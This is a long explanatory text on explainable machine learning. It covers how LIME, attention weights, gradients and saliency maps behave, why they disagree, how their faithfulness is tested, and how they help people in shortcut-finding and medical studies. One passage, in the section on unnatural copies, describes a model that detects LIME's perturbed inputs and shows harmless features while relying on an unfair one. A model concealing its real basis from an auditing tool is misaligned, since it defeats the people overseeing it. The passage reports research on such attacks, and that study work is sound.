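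A decision tree that covers every combination of ten words can have 1,024 end points, too many to read as an explanation. A smaller tree would be readable but would introduce errors again. It also wouldn't give each word a single number, so users would lose the ranking that makes LIME attractive. That loss is probably worth accepting for a short text with one obvious interaction between words, but for a long review it may be better to keep the linear model and report how poorly it fits.

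### When the features change

Differences in segmentation can alter an explanation as much as random sampling can. In Garreau and Mardaoui's example of a network that recognises a shape, a superpixel that contains the whole shape gets a coefficient of 1. If even a tiny part of the shape falls in a neighbouring superpixel, both superpixels get about 0.5 with a wide kernel, because hiding either one stops the network from detecting the shape.

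*LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise in an image can greatly change the sizes of the superpixels, and with them the areas that LIME marks as relevant. Automatic segmentation also works badly when one object partly covers another. LIMEcraft therefore lets a user outline an object, such as a skin lesion, before the software divides the image into superpixels.

Outlining regions by hand is useful for a specific question, such as whether a network uses the lesion or the skin around it. But the explanation then depends partly on what the user expected to matter. If a doctor outlines only the lesion, an important mark elsewhere may fall inside a large background superpixel. Someone searching for an unknown shortcut should compare several segmentations, including some that nobody drew by hand.

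The choice of replacement also matters for real networks. Tan and colleagues compared LIME explanations that used black, white, red, blue, yellow or the superpixel's average colour. The average Jaccard index for the most important superpixel stayed below 0.7, even with more than 2,000 copies. Since this index is either 0 or 1 for each pair of explanations, the top superpixel differed in more than 30% of the comparisons. Some of this disagreement may be sampling noise, but the linear example shows that different replacements can give different explanations even with unlimited copies.

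### Unnatural copies

LIME's altered copies often look nothing like the inputs a model receives in practice. A photograph may lose half its superpixels, and a review may be reduced to a few disconnected words. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* describes the image copies as unrealistic.

As in deletion tests, the network's output may change because the altered copy is unlike the training data rather than because the missing parts mattered. LIME normally removes less of an image than the 90% removed in Hooker and colleagues' most extreme test, but its coefficients can still contain this kind of error.

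Unnatural copies also make it possible to deceive LIME. A model that detected them could use harmless features to classify the copies and an unfair feature to classify real people. LIME's explanation would then show only the harmless features. Garreau and Mardaoui cite 2020 work by Slack and colleagues on adversarial attacks against LIME.

Filling the removed parts of an image with realistic content makes LIME's altered copies look more natural, but the generator that fills them can put back the evidence LIME removed. Given a dog's body without a head, it may draw another dog's head. The network's output would then hardly change, and the head would get a small coefficient even if the network depends on it.

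Another approach is to train the model on masked inputs, so that LIME's masked copies resemble its training data. The training masks should be similar to the ones LIME will use, because training with small grey squares may not prepare a network for large missing superpixels. This is reasonable for a new model that will need explanations, but less useful for a finished one, since retraining produces a different network that may rely on different evidence. The approach also gives up one of LIME's main advantages, which is that it works without access to training.

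### Checking an explanation before using it

The LIME package makes it easy to produce a single explanation and gives no warning if the next run would look different. A basic check needs a few repetitions:

1. Keep the features fixed and run LIME with ten random seeds. Record how often each feature appears near the top, and the range and sign of its coefficient.
2. Refit the same copies with half and twice the kernel width. This is cheap, because the width affects only the regression and the model doesn't need to run again.
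3. Change the features. For tables, try five and six ranges as well as four. For images, try another segmentation and at least two replacement colours.
4. Report R² and the fit's prediction for the original input next to the model's actual output.

For an image network that takes 10 milliseconds per run, running LIME with ten seeds and 1,000 copies per seed takes about 100 seconds. If the coefficients vary mainly between seeds, using more copies will make them more stable. If they vary with the kernel width or the choice of features, the explanation should include these settings and only conclusions that hold for all reasonable choices of them.

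R² depends on the kernel's width. With a wide kernel, a high R² means that the fit works over many heavily altered copies, but it may still be wrong for the original input. With a very narrow kernel, R² may depend on only a handful of copies. Stable coefficients can also be misleading, because the ones that vanished with five ranges would vanish in every run.

The last step is to test the explanation on the model by removing the features it ranks highest. Deleting either word from "not good" raises the model's score, so both words lowered the score of this review. The sign of their effect could not be determined from LIME's coefficients alone because it depended on the kernel width.

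## Where the three tools agree and disagree

Attention weights, gradients and LIME can give the same word different scores even when every calculation is correct, because each uses a different part of the network's computation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives formulas for all three on a transformer small enough to analyse.

### One small transformer, three explanations

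The transformer classifies film reviews as positive or negative and has a single attention layer with several heads. Each word enters as a vector that combines its identity with its position. Each head computes a key and a value from this vector. The head compares the keys with the query of one summary position to get a weight for each word, then uses these weights to average the values. An output layer turns each head's average into a number, and the mean of these numbers is the score. A score above zero means "positive".

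With one head, the score is the familiar weighted sum:

S = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + α_T c_T

Here cₜ is what word t would contribute if it had all the weight. Attention should be most informative in this case, because each weight applies to a single word that isn't mixed with others.

The formulas are easier to read if each word's vector is a single number, e. Let a word's contribution be c = w × e, and let its attention score before the softmax be a × e. The explanations of word t are then:

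- attention: αₜ
- gradient: αₜ × [w + a × (cₜ − S)]
- gradient × input: eₜ × the gradient
- LIME: roughly proportional to αₜcₜ − α₀c₀

In the last formula, α₀ and c₀ belong to the placeholder that replaces a removed word. Lopardo and colleagues multiply LIME's expression by 3/2, which doesn't change the signs or the ranking. The full formulas have vectors and matrices in place of w and a.

Suppose w = 2, a = 0.5 and the review's score is −0.5. One word has e = −1, so its contribution is −2, and its attention weight is 0.02. The placeholder's number is 0.

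| Explanation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gradient | 0.02 × [2 + 0.5 × (−2 + 0.5)] | 0.025 |
| Gradient × input | −1 × 0.025 | −0.025 |
| LIME, without the constant | 0.02 × (−2) − 0 | −0.04 |

The positive gradient and LIME's negative coefficient are consistent. The gradient is positive because raising the word's number slightly from −1 would raise the score, while LIME's coefficient is negative because the word lowers the score compared with the placeholder. Replacing the word with the placeholder and recomputing the attention weights would raise the score from −0.50 to about −0.45.

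The attention weight leaves out everything after the averaging, so a word can have a large weight even if the output layer cancels its value and c is zero. The gradient includes the output layer and how changing the word would shift attention towards or away from it. But for a word whose contribution is close to the average, the attention shift term vanishes and the gradient is α × w, whatever the word is. Multiplying the gradient by the input brings back the word's own content, and the main term becomes αₜcₜ, as in LIME's formula.

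LIME's coefficient for a word also depends on the placeholder that replaces it. If the placeholder gets the same weight and makes the same contribution as the word, the coefficient is close to zero, however much the word adds to the model's score.

When a model has several attention heads, someone also has to choose how to combine their weights, and that choice can change how words rank. For example, a word with weights of 0.6 and 0 in two heads ranks above a word with 0.4 in both if the maximum is used, but below it if the average is used. In an example from Lopardo and colleagues, both the maximum and the average ranked "popular" as the most important word in a review, which neither LIME nor any gradient method did. All the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient × input showed that it counted against a positive rating.

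Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the post-hoc methods give more useful insights than attention weights. That is hard to dispute for this network, because the weights are only one factor in a sum that the other methods cover more fully. It may not hold for deeper networks, where the formulas don't apply. LIME's formula also assumes a long review with no repeated words, although it matched the LIME software well on a review of 99 words, 71 of them distinct.

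They also trained a six-layer transformer and compared LIME with the first layer's average attention on one negative review. The correlation was −0.42, but it was 0.67 when they ignored the signs of LIME's coefficients. Attention and LIME gave large weights to many of the same words, but attention didn't show which way those words pushed the prediction.

### Agreement on real texts

In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues measured how much such methods agree on larger networks. They tested DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer, and a bidirectional LSTM like Jain and Wallace's. For DistilBERT, they used rollout to combine the attention layers. They applied the methods to 500 test texts from each of five datasets and compared the resulting importance rankings with Kendall's tau. They extended the discussion in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022).

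| Network and dataset | Attention and LIME | Attention and integrated gradients | LIME and integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDb reviews | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| LSTM, short film reviews | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| LSTM, pairs of Quora questions | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb reviews | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| DistilBERT, short film reviews | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| DistilBERT, pairs of Quora questions | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

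A tau of 0.65 means that two methods put about 83% of word pairs in the same order. At a tau of 0.11, they agree on the order of about 55% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

On the LSTM, attention agreed less with the other methods (0.18 on average) than those methods agreed with each other (0.43). This fits the low correlations that Jain and Wallace found. On DistilBERT, attention's average was almost the same, 0.17, but agreement among the other methods fell to 0.11. Rejecting attention on DistilBERT because of low agreement would therefore mean rejecting LIME and integrated gradients too.

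Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that attention can't explain a network's prediction if the network doesn't need attention to make it. This objection may apply to the LSTM, whose accuracy on IMDb was 87.4% with equal weights and 87.2% with learned ones. It doesn't apply to DistilBERT on MNLI, a dataset which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Equal weights reduced DistilBERT's accuracy from 77.9% to 59.9%, yet attention's correlations with the other methods were only 0.19 to 0.27.

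### Which method is wrong?

Correlation is symmetric, so a low correlation between two rankings can't show which one is faulty, and it may be that neither is. In the small transformer, the gradient and LIME gave the same word opposite signs, and both were accurate for what they measured.

Kendall's tau can also be low when two methods agree on the important words, because it counts the order of the unimportant ones too. Suppose two methods agree on the most important word in a 20-word review and order the other 19 at random. They are certain to agree only on the 19 of 190 word pairs that include the top word, so tau averages 0.10. In a film review shown by Neely and colleagues, almost every method highlighted "technically", so a reader would probably have called the heatmaps similar, but the average correlation was 0.01.

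They also question whether there is a single correct ranking of words by importance. If two words in different sentences contradict each other, neither is clearly more important, so two methods that rank them differently can both be faithful.

Disagreement is more informative when two methods estimate the same quantity. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but their average correlation was only 0.28. Neely and colleagues infer that users can't treat them as interchangeable. The low correlation suggests that at least one approximates Shapley values badly, though not which one. High agreement can also be uninformative about quality. Grad-SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.94 for the LSTM on IMDb reviews, largely because Grad-SHAP is built on integrated gradients.

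In 2021, Neely and colleagues recommended dedicated diagnostic tests instead of correlations. In 2022, they also suggested checking whether explanations match human intuition for the task, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### What practitioners do when explanations conflict

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and gradients in their work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable.

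Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Suppose two methods explain why a model refused a loan, and a plus sign means that a feature favoured refusal:

| Rank | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bankruptcy (+) | Bankruptcy (−) |
| 2 | Salary (−) | Age (+) |
| 3 | Age (+) | Debt (+) |

The lists share two of three features, so feature agreement is 0.67. Only bankruptcy has the same rank and only age has the same sign, so rank agreement and sign agreement are both 0.33. No feature matches in both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement, the strictest measure, is 0.

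For an LSTM that classified news, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For photographs, agreement depended on the units the methods scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored the same superpixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels.

The disagreements followed a pattern. On records of criminal defendants with seven features each, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. Much of this conflict probably arises because the first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution.

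Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations of these predictions to 13 academic researchers and 12 people from industry, and asked which they would rely on. Participants often chose Kernel SHAP when it was one of the options. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. But the question didn't specify how the explanation would be used, and knowing this could have given participants a reason to prefer one.

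A different response is to train the model so that its explanations conflict less. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control the amount of disagreement. This could spare users some confusion, but explanations that agree can still be misleading.

### When LIME and SmoothGrad coincide

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that SmoothGrad, a gradient method, and C-LIME, a variant of LIME, give exactly the same explanation under certain conditions. C-LIME, short for "continuous LIME", adds random noise to the input instead of hiding parts of it, then fits a linear model to the outputs.

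For one input, the slope of a fitted line is the covariance of the input and the output, divided by the variance of the input. A result called Stein's lemma shows that when the noise is Gaussian, following the bell curve, this ratio equals the average gradient over the noisy copies:

cov(a, f(a)) / σ² = average of f′(a)

Here a is a noisy copy of the input and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The left side is C-LIME's coefficient and the right side is SmoothGrad's.

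For f(x) = x³ at x = 1, with σ = 0.5, the plain gradient is 3. SmoothGrad averages 3a² over the noisy copies a, which gives 3 × (1² + 0.5²) = 3.75. A line fitted to many noisy copies also has a slope of 3.75.

The proof has several conditions:

- The features are continuous numbers, such as sales figures or pixel values.
- Both methods use the same Gaussian noise, centred on the input.
- C-LIME weights all copies equally, fits a linear model and has no penalty or limit on the number of features.
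- The number of copies is large enough for both averages to settle.

The result also holds only if the model's output has no jumps. For a random forest, whose output jumps, SmoothGrad gives zero, while a line fitted to the output can still have a slope. The result applies to averages of signed gradients, so it doesn't cover saliency maps that take absolute values before averaging.

Agarwal and colleagues tested small neural networks on artificial data, company bankruptcies and online shopping. The two explanations were very close with 100 copies, far fewer than the theory required. SmoothGrad needed fewer copies to stabilize and changed less when the input changed slightly, so it is the better choice when gradients are available.

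Ordinary LIME meets few of these conditions. It switches words or superpixels on and off, usually weights the perturbed copies unequally and often reports only a few features, so its disagreement with SmoothGrad doesn't mean either method has failed. The theorem does show that gradient and perturbation methods are less fundamentally different than they look. It matters more which changes to the input a method considers and how it averages their effects.

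### A limit on complete attributions

Another theorem concerns how much anyone can infer from certain attributions, however accurately they are computed. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the individual models' attributions.

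The theorem also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough, which neural networks easily are. Under these assumptions, complete and linear attributions can do no better than random guessing at showing how the model behaves near the input, such as whether slightly raising a feature would raise the output.

When a model has only one feature, completeness alone prevents an attribution score from showing how a small change in that feature would affect the output. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at a baseline. Suppose the baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 1. One model outputs x. Another model's output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls at a rate of 2, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both outputs increase by 1 from baseline to input, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in both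 cases. But a slight increase in x from 1 would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

The theorem applies only to complete methods, so it covers integrated gradients and the Shapley values that Kernel SHAP estimates, but not attention weights, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or LIME in their usual forms.

A method that the theorem doesn't cover can still be unreliable. The plain gradient correctly distinguishes the two models, giving 1 and −2, but it can't show that both outputs would fall to 0 at the baseline. The theorem is also a worst-case result over all the models that the flexible class allows. A particular trained network may behave more regularly, but a user would need separate evidence of that. Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which can work better than a complicated attribution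 method.

### Three tests with three winners

Testing the explanations on the model doesn't always settle which is best, because the tests can disagree as well. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common criteria:

- Infidelity treats the scores as predictions of how far the output will change when the input changes, and takes the average squared error. Lower is better.
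- Sufficiency keeps only the highest-ranked features and measures how far the output drops. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness removes the highest-ranked features and measures how far the output drops. Higher is better.

In their example, a model gives a score of 20 to an input with four features. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations, using single removals for infidelity and the top two features for the other criteria.

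| Explanation | Scores of the four features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is 0. But its top two features give a score of only 1 without the others, so its sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19, the worst of the three. Explanation C ranks the third and fourth features highest. Removing them leaves only A's top two, so the score again drops to 1, which gives C the best comprehensiveness. C does better than A on sufficiency and comprehensiveness but worse on infidelity, and better than B on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency.

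The cause is interaction between features, as in "not good", because the criteria remove different combinations of them.

Shanklin and colleagues built this example to prove that such reversals are possible, so it doesn't show how common they are. Real networks produce similar conflicts. In the pixel-removal tests, for example, Grad-CAM had the worst deletion score and nearly the best insertion score. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of criterion should depend on what an explanation claims and what people will use it for. That approach is more useful than averaging the criteria, which could hide a failure on the one that matters. But the purpose may not settle every choice. In their case study of notices that tell US consumers why a lender refused them credit, the setting justified some parts of a proposed test and left others undecided.

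### The question behind each score

Attention weights show where a layer took its average from, which is useful to someone studying that layer.

The gradient shows how a tiny change to the input would affect the prediction, so it suits someone asking how sensitive a classifier is to small changes in a photograph's pixels. LIME is more useful for finding which words or regions a prediction depends on, because it estimates the effect of removing parts of the input, averaged over many combinations of other missing parts. For a question about one particular removal, such as whether a review would still be classified as negative without the word "waste", running the model on the shortened review gives a more direct answer than any of the three tools.

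## Uses in practice and what people gain from the explanations

Researchers test whether explanations help people by giving them a task, such as spotting a flawed model or predicting a model's output, and checking whether they do better with explanations. Experiments on the model alone can show whether an explanation is faithful to the model, but not whether seeing it improves anyone's decisions.

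### Finding shortcuts

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

Researchers showed ten predictions from a classifier of wolves and huskies to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing LIME explanations of the predictions.

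| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Before seeing the explanations, even the students who mentioned snow also guessed at other patterns. Afterwards, they were much more certain that snow was the deciding factor.

The explanations clearly helped, but Ribeiro and colleagues had planted the flaw and made it unusually easy to see. The classifier depended almost entirely on one visible feature, and both of its mistakes pointed to that feature. No group of students looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the improvement. The study shows that people can recognise a flaw when LIME displays it plainly, but not how often LIME would reveal one in an ordinary model.

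In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case, in which the user doesn't know what the shortcut might be. They also planted shortcuts, so they could verify that the models relied on them. They tested three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, measures of how a model responds to a concept that a person has chosen, and rankings of the training examples behind a prediction. All three were ineffective when the user didn't know the shortcut, especially when it was something like a blurred background rather than a visible object.

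Blur is hard to identify from a heatmap because the map shows where the evidence is, but not which property of that region matters. Most people will think of snow if the highlighted region contains it. But when a classifier relies on blur, even a faithful map can only highlight the background, and a user may see grass or a wall there and never think about focus.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that feature attribution methods sometimes indicated that a model relied on a shortcut when it didn't. Such false alarms could lead a developer to reject a sound model.

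*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, concluding that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It evaluates them by comparing explanations of models that use a shortcut with explanations of models that don't. But a measurable difference between the two sets doesn't mean that a person who sees only one would notice a problem, and developers usually have only one model, with no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

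It seems best to use an explanation to form suspicions about what a model relies on, and then test them on the model. Someone who suspects that a classifier uses snow to tell wolves from huskies can put a husky on a snowy background and see whether the label changes. This can also show that a suspicion is wrong, because changing a feature that the model ignores won't affect the output. The test can't help if nobody suspects the right feature.

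### Choosing and repairing a classifier

Shortcuts are often easier to recognise in text, because the explanation names the word. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on posts from online newsgroups to separate texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. It was 94% accurate on test posts, but for one post LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the most important words. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Removing the message headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

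Ribeiro and colleagues built a second classifier after manually removing many features that wouldn't work elsewhere. They tested both classifiers on new web pages, 819 for each class.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned little that applied outside the newsgroups. Someone choosing between the classifiers by test accuracy would still have picked the original one.

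Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. The workers knew the basics of religion but weren't experts in machine learning. Each saw six posts, with up to six important words from each classifier shown side by side. The researchers repeated this with 100 workers for each way of producing and selecting explanations. Workers were good at finding the better classifier in every version. They did best with LIME explanations of posts chosen by submodular pick, which selects explanations covering the most important features.

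In another experiment, crowd workers improved the original classifier:

1. Ten workers each saw ten posts, with ten important words per post, and marked the words that the classifier shouldn't use.
2. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words, once for each worker, which produced ten new classifiers.
3. Five more workers cleaned each of the ten in the same way, which produced 50 classifiers.
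4. Another five workers cleaned each of the 50, which produced 250.

The workers' deletions raised accuracy on the web pages, which the workers never saw or knew about. Each worker took an average of 3.6 minutes per round of cleaning, so three rounds took just under 11 minutes. The workers improved the classifier more when submodular pick chose the posts than when the posts were chosen at random. They removed about 200 words on average with submodular pick and 157 with random posts. They also largely agreed on which words to remove. At least half of the workers chose 174 of the 200 words, and all of them chose 68.

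This task suits LIME well because this kind of cleaning needs only a list of the words a model uses, and LIME had been good at finding those in simple models. The workers only had to know that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, so the exact accuracy of its coefficient hardly mattered.

The experiment had no group that marked words without seeing explanations, for example from a list of the most common words in the posts, so some of the improvement might have come from common sense about vocabulary. However, Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same collection by Groce and colleagues, whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes and still didn't notice its serious problems, which suggests that looking at raw examples isn't enough.

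### Heatmaps for doctors

Doctors often know what a disease should look like in an image, so researchers commonly ask them whether a heatmap marks the right place. *PulmoX-Net*, which presents a network for classifying chest X-rays, reports that clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps and gave them an average of 4.39 out of 5 for clinical plausibility. Ninety-five of the heatmaps at least partly matched the region where the clinicians expected the abnormality. Nine showed signs that the network was responding to artefacts in the image.

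All 100 heatmaps came from correct predictions, so the review can't show whether a doctor could use a heatmap to recognise a wrong prediction. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, on screening immigrants and refugees for tuberculosis, shows heatmaps for five X-rays that a network correctly called abnormal and five that it wrongly called abnormal. Grad-CAM and XRAI, another saliency method, generally marked similar regions in these images, although they sometimes diverged, so two methods can agree on the location of an abnormality that doesn't exist.

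*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* measured how Grad-CAM heatmaps affected radiologists' accuracy and speed. Three radiologists assessed 912 scans, first without the heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, so mistakes fell from about 30 per radiologist to about one. They also took roughly 25% less time.

This result is weaker support for heatmaps than it appears, because the radiologists had already seen the same scans, which could have made the second reading faster and more accurate. A heatmap also shows where the network detected something suspicious, so the benefit may come from having a second opinion rather than from understanding the prediction. A better test would use new scans and show some radiologists only the network's prediction and others the prediction with a heatmap.

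### Saliency maps in dense breasts

Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many tumours do, and can hide them. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) examined whether saliency maps also locate cancers less well in dense breasts. The study used 1,345 images of breasts with cancer, from 751 patients, in which radiologists had outlined the lesions. Jaheen trained 15 networks of three designs to tell malignant lesions from benign ones and made maps with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion. Each map came from a network trained without images of that patient.

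The audit scored each map in two ways. A map scored a hit if its brightest point was within 5 millimetres of the lesion. The other score compares the lesion with the rest of the breast:

score = log₂(average saliency inside the lesion / average saliency in the rest of the breast)

Suppose a lesion covers 2% of the breast and gets 6% of the total saliency. Its average saliency is 0.06 / 0.02 = 3, and the average elsewhere is 0.94 / 0.98 = 0.96. The ratio is about 3.1, and the score is about 1.6. Each extra point doubles the ratio. A map that spreads its saliency evenly scores 0 for a lesion of any size, so a large lesion doesn't automatically give a map a good score.

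Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on 44% of the lesions in dense breasts and 58% of those in other breasts. The table gives the differences for all three methods, with negative numbers meaning that the maps were worse in dense breasts. The adjusted figures compare cases that are similar in factors such as lesion type and size.

| Method | Hits per 100 cancers | Hits, adjusted | Saliency score | Saliency score, adjusted |
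|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Much of the difference came from the kinds of cancer in each group. In dense breasts, 59% of the lesions were calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), compared with 32% in other breasts. Maps for calcifications scored 1.81 points lower than maps for solid lumps. After adjustment and a correction for testing several methods, only occlusion's saliency score differed significantly between the groups, and most of that difference came from one network design. When Jaheen let the effects of lesion type and other factors vary between methods, none of the adjusted differences in this score was significant.

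The unadjusted figures still matter to patients, because they describe the maps that women with dense breasts would receive. Adjustment may also remove part of a real effect if dense tissue hides some kinds of lesion more than others, because density then influences which cancers radiologists find.

Jaheen used three controls to find out whether the image, the saliency method or the classifier was responsible:

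- **The image.** A simple filter that marks small bright spots, without using any network, scored 0.44 points lower in dense breasts. Lesions there stand out less. The unadjusted differences were larger than this for all three saliency methods, but only occlusion's was significantly larger after correction.
- **The saliency method.** Grad-CAM maps of networks with random weights showed no difference between dense and other breasts. The same was true of integrated gradients on the one design that Jaheen tested. The calculation alone therefore doesn't explain the problem.
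- **The classifier.** Jaheen filled in each lesion with surrounding tissue and measured how much the output fell, compared with filling in other regions of the same shape. The networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts. They were also less accurate there.

The classifier control matters because a faithful map should highlight a lesion less if the network relies on it less. A map that scores poorly because it misses a cancer may therefore be correctly showing that the classifier used something else, and a different saliency method wouldn't fix that. The maps did contain information about the networks, since in at least 94% of the images, removing the highest-ranked pixels and filling the gaps from their neighbours lowered the output more than removing the lowest-ranked ones did.

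The audit used old film images from one collection, and a radiologist had found a lesion in every image. So it can't show what the maps highlight when dense tissue hides a cancer completely, which is the most worrying case in screening.

### Court cases and power faults

*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* uses attention to predict which laws apply to a court case and to show which sentences support each prediction. A pretrained network turns each sentence of the case into a vector separately. Each law has its own three attention heads, with queries computed from the law's text. The explanation is made up of the sentence with the largest weight in each head, so it has at most three sentences. For the Indian law against theft from a building, one explanation was a sentence about a complainant who found his storeroom open and his machinery missing.

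Each weight therefore applies to a single sentence, without the mixing found in recurrent networks. The paper tests the selected sentences first by removing them and then by removing all the others.

| Cases | Prediction disappears without the sentences | Prediction remains with only these sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Indian courts, 100 laws | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| European Court of Human Rights, 10 articles | 12.2% | 90.2% |

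The selected sentences were usually enough for the prediction but often not necessary, particularly in the European cases. The likely reason given in the paper is that those case descriptions are long and repetitive. The test doesn't include randomly chosen sentences for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the 90.2% is due to attention. If the facts are repeated often enough, other sentences might produce the same prediction.

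The paper suggests that users could discard predictions whose explanations make no sense. This would be valuable because only 45% of the laws predicted for the Indian cases were correct. But nobody tested whether lawyers can use the attention explanations this way. The only human ratings in the paper are of explanations written by language models, and the paper's own authors gave those ratings.

LIME is used to explain predictions made from tables of measurements. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) trained a small neural network to detect power system faults from the current and voltage in each of three phases. The network was 99% accurate on test data. They used LIME to show which measurements supported or opposed individual predictions, and Kernel SHAP to explain both individual predictions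 and the whole model. A language model then turned the results into five short points for people without technical training.

An engineer could use a LIME explanation to check whether a fault warning depends on physically sensible signals. However, Nanduri and colleagues show LIME explanations for only two fault predictions, one correct and one wrong. They report a fidelity of 1.00 and a stability of 0.998 for Kernel SHAP, but they give no results for the similar measures they define for LIME.

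Nanduri and colleagues also show how easy it is to misread signed scores. In one Kernel SHAP explanation of a wrong prediction, the average output is 0.445 and the six contributions lower it to about 0, which means "no fault". But the accompanying text describes them as seeming to point towards a fault. A language model could make the same mistake in fluent prose, and a reader who sees only the prose would have no numbers to check.

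### Predicting what a model will do

If people understand a model, they should be able to predict its output for new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used this idea to test five kinds of explanation, including LIME and anchors, on text and tabular data. Their two types of test asked people to predict either the model's output for a new input or how changing an input would affect the output.

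Few of the explanations clearly helped. LIME improved people's predictions of the model's output on tabular data, and a method that uses typical examples improved their predictions for changed inputs. These results don't support the general claim that seeing important features lets people understand a model.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compares the human results with those of computer programs trained to do the prediction task. The figures given here are for programs trained on only 16 examples.

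| Explanation | People's accuracy | Programs' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 82.3% |
| Anchors | 75.8% | 89.2% |
| LIME | 81.9% | 94.2% |

With 1,000 training examples, the programs reached 100% with LIME and 88.7% without an explanation. LIME's output therefore contained more information about the prediction than people managed to use. But each program received an explanation of the prediction it had to guess, which may have made the task too easy. If nearly all the large coefficients favour one class, that class is probably the answer. The human figures have margins of 7 to 9 percentage points, so the size of LIME's benefit is also uncertain.

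Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a similar test for explanations that language models write about their own answers. They divide the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

By this formula, the table's results for people give a gain of (0.819 − 0.707) / (1 − 0.707) = 0.38 for LIME and 0.17 for anchors. Mayne and colleagues found gains of 0.11 to 0.37 for 18 language models. Their numbers aren't directly comparable with LIME's, because the questions were different and other language models made the predictions instead of people.

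Their study is still relevant because it measures harm as well as average benefit. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models gave the wrong answer. An average gain can hide such cases, and a doctor or lender may care more about them than about the average.

### Trust and understanding

Asking people what they think of an explanation is a poor substitute for testing what they have learned from it. Hase and Bansal also asked their participants to rate the explanations, and the ratings didn't predict how much the explanations helped.

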